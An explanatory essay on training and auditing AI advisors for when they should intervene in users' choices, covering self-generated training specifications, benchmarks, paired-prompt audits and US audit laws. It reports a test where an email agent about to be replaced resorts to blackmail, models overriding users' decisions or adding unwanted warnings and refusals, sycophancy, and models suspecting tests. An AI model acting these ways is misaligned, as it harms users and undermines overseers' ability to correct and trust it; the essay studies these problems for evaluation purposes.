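Unlike a simulated outcome or a list of missing details, a written specification can cover what an advisor should do when a well-informed user still wants something the advisor considers unwise. The one in *SIGMA*, a paper from October 2026 by researchers at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, draws on Claude's constitution and has eight sections. It includes a principle about respecting users' choices and another about understanding what they mean. Under the second, the model should ask if a request is ambiguous or seems to rest on a mistake, but go with its best guess if a question would be more of a burden than a help. It also shouldn't "manufacture ambiguity to avoid work".

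A model can't learn much from a principle without cases to practise on. *SIGMA* has the model, in this case Qwen 3.6-27B, produce them itself:

1. The model writes short starting situations, 935 in all, from a list of 12 subject areas (such as health and relationships) and three sources of danger.
2. For each attempt at a task, it receives one situation and one randomly chosen section of the specification. It writes two prompts that differ in a single decisive fact, and a checklist for grading the answers to each.
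3. It checks that a good sample answer passes, that bad ones fail, that the checklist agrees with the specification and that the task isn't too easy. If a check fails, it revises the task.
4. It answers the finished prompts and grades its own answers.

Two training examples about resigning might differ only in whether the user has signed a contract for a new job. The advisor should just write the resignation letter if the user has signed, but should also mention the user's savings if not. A model that always warns or never warns would get one of the two wrong.

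The researchers tried two ways of training on the results. In one, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt with the specification in front of it, and they trained it on the best answer that fully complied. In the other, they used reinforcement learning with

reward = checklist score × specification score.

An answer that meets four of five checklist items and complies with six of the eight sections of the specification scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Because the scores are multiplied, a model can't make up for ignoring the specification by meeting every checklist item.

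Training on single exchanges changed how the model behaved in quite different settings. In one test, an email agent that is about to be replaced can resort to blackmail or other unethical acts. The first method reduced the rate of such acts from 79.1 to 3.8 percent, and the second to 9.0 percent. The changes were much smaller in the tests closest to advice. When a user challenged it on a factual question, the model ended with the correct answer 84.2 percent of the time before training and about 86 percent afterwards. It wrongly refused 1.2 percent of harmless requests before training and 0.8 or 1.6 percent afterwards, depending on the method.

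None of these tests measures paternalism, so a model could pass them all and still press every user to keep a steady job. The best evidence that the principles about helpfulness matter comes from training without them. A model trained on only the safety and ethics sections scored 66.8 on harmless tasks, down from 76.6 before training, while training on the full specification left the score unchanged. But the researchers removed the whole chapter on helpfulness, so the result doesn't show what effect the principle about paternalism has. The training tasks also focused on three other sources of danger: a user who may mean harm, outside material that contains instructions, and a model that may serve its own ends. These didn't include a well-meaning user who is about to make a mistake.

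The reward reflects the judgment first of the people who wrote the specification and then of the model, which writes the tasks and checklists and grades the answers. *SIGMA* warns that this amplifies the model's own interpretation. If the model takes "make the risks clear" to mean a paragraph of caveats, its checklists will require one and its grades will reward it. Its grades could also reward an empty "but you know best", the kind of phrase that swayed the grader in Sharma and colleagues' test. The checks in step 3 are unlikely to catch such errors, because the same model runs them. Developers could have people who disagree about security and ambition write some of the checklists, so that an answer has to satisfy more than one idea of what is good for the user.

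## Auditing that judgment

When the same model writes the training tasks and grades the answers, high scores can't show that it has learned good judgment. Someone else has to test it. An audit of an advisor needs to establish four things:

1. The advisor intervenes when there is a gap.
2. It holds back when there is none.
3. When it intervenes, it gives its real reason.
4. Once the user has heard the reason and decided, it does what the user decided.

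Someone who wants advisors to serve users' longer-term interests might waive the last requirement when the stakes are high. The first two requirements produce four possible outcomes, shown here for the traveller who asks what to pack for Saturday.

| | Advisor intervenes | Advisor answers as asked |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap** (the ticket is for Friday) | Warranted: it mentions the date | Missed gap: it only writes the list |
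| **No gap** (the ticket is for Saturday) | Unwarranted: it questions the date | Correct restraint: it writes the list |

An audit has to cover both rows, because an advisor that questions every date would pass an audit of only the cases with a gap. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) similarly divides factual cases by whether the user is right about a sum and whether the model agrees. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, so the number of agreements alone is little evidence of it.

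### The base-rate problem

Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations contain a real gap, and a model intervenes in 90 percent of those conversations and 10 percent of the other 950. It makes 45 warranted interventions and 95 unwarranted ones, so about 68 percent of its interventions are unwarranted, even though it handles nine in ten conversations of each kind correctly.

The result depends heavily on how common gaps are. The table keeps the model the same and changes only the number of gaps.

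| Gaps per 1,000 conversations | Warranted | Unwarranted | Share unwarranted | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% | 11 |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% | 2.1 |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 31% | 0.44 |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% | 0.11 |

The last column compares the model with one that never intervenes. Let *M* be the harm from a missed gap and *U* the harm from an unwarranted intervention. With 50 gaps, never intervening causes 50*M* of harm, while this model causes 5*M* + 95*U*. The model is better if 45*M* > 95*U*, that is, if a missed gap is more than about 2.1 times as bad as an unwarranted intervention. This assumes that intervening on a gap always prevents the harm.

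It can be fine for most interventions to be unwarranted. Missing a flight is easily a hundred times worse than reading one needless line about the date. But a needless intervention does much more harm relative to what it might prevent if the advisor withholds a resignation letter from someone who has already signed a contract for a new job.

How cautious the model should be about intervening also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a more reserved version catches only 70 percent of the 50 gaps but wrongly intervenes in just 2 percent of the other conversations. It makes 35 warranted interventions and 19 unwarranted ones, so only 35 percent of its interventions are unwarranted, but it misses 15 gaps instead of the first version's 5. The total harm from its errors is 15*M* + 19*U*, which is lower than the first version's unless a missed gap is more than 7.6 times as bad as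 an unwarranted intervention.

*RESCUE* (2026) found the same problem with alarms that predict when a robot is about to fail. In its two main tests with capable robots, no alarm clearly reduced costs compared with never intervening, even though some alarms predicted failure well. Having the robot attempt a scripted recovery after an alarm, instead of stopping and resetting it, reduced the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13. An advisor's caveats and refusals may differ in the same way, so an audit should count them separately.

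Low error rates can also be misleading when there are many chances to make an error. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a warning system for drivers that limits false alarms to a fixed share of short time windows. With a limit of 1 percent, the system still produced 58 false alarms per hour of safe driving, though this rate is based on only about six minutes of such driving. An advisor that checks every message for a gap between what the user asks for and what they need could also annoy users with frequent false alarms.

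### Two benchmarks

*HumanAgencyBench*, published in September 2025, tests some of these requirements. For each of six dimensions, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 simulated user messages and rated their quality, and an automated process selected 500 of them. OpenAI's o3 then scored the replies of 20 models, starting each reply at 10 points and deducting points for each fault on a list.

| Dimension | What the user does | Average score |
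|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Leaves out crucial information | 12.8% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a liking for palindromic numbers, above money or other ordinary benefits | 41.6% |
| Correct Misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 30.7% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 38.7% |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% |
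| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% |

Models' scores varied widely around these averages. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9 percent for clarifying questions, while 12 of the 20 models scored below 10 percent. But Sonnet's score dropped after almost any addition to the prompt, such as a word limit. Anthropic's models averaged 60.7 percent for handing important decisions back to the user, and OpenAI's averaged 21.2 percent. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current products behave.

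The main weakness for an audit is that most dimensions cover only one row of the two-by-two table. Every test of clarifying questions leaves out crucial information, so a model that always asked good questions would do very well. The test of unusual values is closest to a test of restraint, because the user has said what matters and the model only has to accept it. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on this test, at 23.3 percent. They may have intervened readily whether or not there was a gap, and an auditor can't distinguish that from good judgment using an overall average.

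*HumanAgencyBench* also acknowledges that agreeing with users and supporting their agency can differ. A model loses points if it agrees to be the user's partner or financial adviser, although accepting arguably respects the user's choice. Experienced users may also know that their request is ambiguous and prefer a good guess to a clarifying question.

The fourth requirement, doing what the user decides, needs a different kind of test. Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, measured how far a user's instruction could move a model away from the option with the higher payoff. They borrowed the setting from a famous experiment in which children could eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. Each trial has up to 15 rounds, and the test has two parts:

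- **Active probe.** The model can take one marshmallow now or get two at the end. The user orders it to take one now.
- **Passive probe.** The model can start receiving one marshmallow per round or get three at the end. The user orders it to wait.

Obeying lowers the payoff whether the order is to act or to wait, so a model can't appear obedient just because it tends to act or wait. The researchers average the two rates of obedience into an index from 0 to 1. They also report the rates separately, because a model that obeys only orders to act and one that obeys only orders to wait would both score 0.5.

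Each of twelve models received both probes 20 times. Seven mostly obeyed in both, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini almost always disobeyed in both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 always waited when told to, but always refused when told to take the marshmallow. The remaining model seemed to disobey orders to wait, but mostly because it treated the last round as already over.

Bühler and colleagues call a model exploitable if it obeys in the active probe, and they favour models that can be stopped without being exploitable. For advice, obeying could be the better behaviour. If a user has heard the concern and says "I know. Write it," the middle view requires the advisor to write the letter, and an advisor that refuses has overruled the user. The probes also give the marshmallows to the model, so they don't show what it would do when obeying leaves the user worse off. The sample is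 also small, and a result of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 83 percent.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes described the order to wait as a test or an attempt at manipulation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently with real users, which is a problem for any benchmark built from artificial situations.

### Paired prompts

Auditors can find out what makes an advisor intervene by sending it two messages that differ in one respect. The studies of autism disclosure and covert steering varied a stated trait and the user's leaning, respectively. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) asks the same question with and without a false belief from the user, and allows the answers yes, no or uncertain. If the belief changes a correct answer to a wrong one, the model has adopted the user's mistake. If it changes a correct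 answer to "uncertain", the model has abandoned the correct answer without adopting the mistake, which a count of wrong answers would miss.

Auditors could reuse the earlier pair of resignation requests, in which only one user has signed a contract for a new job. Pairs can also test whether the advisor gives its real reason. If it says it is raising a concern because the user is saving for a home, the auditor can delete any mention of that goal from the earlier conversations and repeat the request. If the advisor still raises the concern but gives a different reason, the goal probably wasn't what prompted it.

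Users need to see the reason too. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), participants used the chat evidence behind a model's inferences about them to tell whether the model had misread context or simply invented something, and to decide what to correct. An advisor that says "given your priorities" is much harder to correct than one that says "in March you told me you were saving for a home".

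Paired prompts can show that a detail changed the advice, but not whether it should have. For example, someone who mentions being autistic may want different advice. Wording can also distort the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that how much models give in depends on whether the user phrases a claim as a question or an assertion. It also criticises a benchmark for changing the timing and strength of a user's objection at once, which makes it hard to tell which mattered.

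An audit also needs pairs in which the user is right, because testing only mistaken users would miss cases where a model rejects a valid correction. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had got wrong and had a simulated user tentatively suggest the right answer. Even with the paper's own training method, which was designed to avoid excessive scepticism, the three models tested accepted the correction only 65 to 80 percent of the time.

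### Real conversations

Companies can check how their models behave in actual use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations and in 25 percent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they didn't.

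The grader checked whether the advisor would push back, hold its position when challenged, praise in proportion to merit and speak frankly. These criteria detect an advisor that gives in too easily but not one that interferes too much, and they could penalise an advisor for respecting a user's decision. A user who says "You're wrong, my savings will last a year" is disputing a fact, and the advisor should hold its position if the figures support it. But if the user says "I know they won't last, write the letter anyway", they have made a decision, and a grader that misses this difference will count writing the letter as sycophancy.

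Anthropic says it has begun to monitor honesty and respect for autonomy as well. The large analysis by Sharma and colleagues already covered some excessive intervention, such as Claude telling users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers.

Transcripts also leave out what happened after the conversation. Anthropic notes that it can't tell from them whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom users would otherwise have asked. A grader also can't see a gap between what a user asks for and what they need if nothing in the chat reveals it. If the traveller doesn't paste the ticket into the chat, the conversation looks like a harmless request for a packing list.

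Another option is to start from a real conversation and control what follows. Lim and Neo (2026) did this for coding agents in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut 100 public coding sessions partway through and had a second model write the user's next messages to steer towards a situation they wanted to test. In one situation, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions, so a model that changed anything had treated a question as an instruction. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so about twice as often as the model with the next-highest rate among the three tested.

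An AI judge found the continuations almost as realistic as the original sessions. When it compared each type with other real sessions, it picked the continuations as more realistic 42 percent of the time, the original sessions 43 percent, and scenarios written from scratch 29 percent. In 900 audits, no model said outright that it was being tested, though five seemed to suspect it.

The same method could test advice. An auditor could take a real conversation about work, cut it before the user asks for a resignation letter, and write two continuations, one with a gap between what the user asks for and what the user needs, and one without. Programmers publish coding sessions, but few people publish conversations about their marriage or their debts, so the auditor would need the company's help or users who donate their chats.

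### Follow-up surveys

The most direct way to learn what happened is to ask users some weeks later. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends comparing people with and without an agent's support, or comparing policies such as acting at once, asking for confirmation first and not intervening. It also recommends tracking whether people become less able to act alone, for instance whether they make fewer attempts without the agent, which a survey that asked only about regret would miss.

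The users who answer a survey may not be typical. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users regret following the advice, and 20 percent of them reply, compared with 40 percent of the others. The company receives 80 replies from users with regrets and 240 from users without, so it reports a regret rate of 25 percent when the true rate is 40 percent. Auditors can reduce this bias by recruiting users before the conversation and paying them to reply, though users who agree to this may differ from the rest.

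### Who decides whether there was a gap

Every method so far needs someone to label which conversations contained a gap, and this is the hardest part of an audit. Even small labeling errors matter when gaps are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations with 50 gaps, an auditor who labels 95 percent of each kind correctly will correctly mark about 48 gaps and wrongly mark about 48 more. Because the model intervenes in 90 percent of conversations with a gap and 10 percent of those without one, it will appear to catch only half the gaps instead of 90 percent.

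The user is the obvious judge of what a request meant, but their view may change once they see the model's. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), people decided what apps should be allowed to do and then saw a model's decision. The two decisions differed in 611 cases, and users still disagreed with the model in 42 percent of these after seeing its decision. Judged by users' later answers instead of their first ones, the model's errors in these cases fall from 611 to about 257. These figures don't show whether the model pointed out something useful or merely persuaded them.

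**The user can judge the advice later**, knowing how things turned out. This helps when the advisor had to choose between a passing impulse and a lasting aim, but the user may, like Thomas, approve of whatever the advisor recommended.

**An expert** is the best judge when the gap depends on a fact or an established standard. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) uses clinical guidelines to judge a model's advice to simulated caregivers of pets, children and elderly relatives, who press the model to agree with them. A guideline could also settle the warfarin case. Guidelines don't cover whether a person should put a home before recognition at work, and a career counsellor who decided that would be supplying values as well as expertise.

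A panel can show how much people disagree. For *HumanAgencyBench*, 468 people assessed 900 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the agreement between one person and the average of the others was 0.32. Agreement between o3 and the average person was higher, at 0.58, but an AI grader that matches the average can still be wrong by the standards of many individual users. *Recognition Without Authorization* argues against judging advice by any single standard, because communities differ on what good advice is. It also found that models hedged most on topics such as abuse and controlling behaviour, where the online community it studied was most inclined to tell people to leave. An audit that counted only unwarranted interventions would record that hedging as harmless.

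A sensible audit would use different judges for different gaps between what users ask for and what they need. The user can say what an incomplete request meant, and a document or an expert can show whether a belief is false. For a conflict between impulse and lasting aims, the user's later view is probably the best available evidence, as long as the auditor also records outcomes that the advisor couldn't have produced by persuading the user. When the disagreement is about values, auditors should report the split instead of a majority verdict. They can still check, without deciding who was right, whether the advisor gave its reason and then did what the user decided.

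### What outside auditors can obtain

Anyone can send test messages to a public model and compare the answers with the developer's published rules. Outsiders normally can't see private conversations, what the model remembers about users, or the preference models used in training. Lim and Neo point out that independent evaluators can't monitor real use, the method developers used to find many cases of agents overstepping their instructions.

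New American laws do little to change this for ordinary advice. Illinois went furthest, with a law signed in July 2026. Starting in 2028, it requires developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay for an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). It also gives auditors rights of access and sets rules for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the safety plans it regulates concern catastrophic risks, so a company could comply fully without showing an auditor any conversations about resigning.

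In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditors. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other sets up a public registry of auditors with standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The registry is due by January 2029. A 2025 California Assembly analysis of the registry bill defined a covered audit as one required by another state law, so the registry regulates audits but doesn't require them. Under the version described in a California Senate analysis, the auditor gives the company a report with its results and supporting documents. Virginia has only asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

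Laws about chatbots come closer to regulating the content of advice, but they mostly protect children. From January 2027, a New York law will prohibit "flattery or sycophancy" towards minors, though it leaves open where encouragement ends and flattery begins (Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*). California's Adam's Law requires operators to find out each user's age or protect everyone as if they were minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). It also requires them to assess risks before releasing new products. Twelve states have laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists their common themes as disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, safeguards for minors, crisis protocols and a ban on posing as a licensed professional.

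The nearest thing to official guidance on auditing sycophancy is a letter that attorneys general from 42 states and territories sent to 13 companies in December 2025 (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). They asked for tests before release and for independent audits that regulators could review, according to PYMNTS. The letter has no legal force of its own, and it doesn't address advisors that override people.

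None of these measures requires a company to show an auditor how often its model wrongly intervenes in an adult's decisions, or how often it fails to intervene when it should. Companies could volunteer a record of when the model intervened, a sample of conversations from users who consent, and permission to withhold some low-stakes warnings at random. Without these, an auditor can still run paired prompts through an ordinary subscription, but can't find out how often real users need something other than what they ask for, and so can't calculate what share of the model's interventions are unwarranted in practice.
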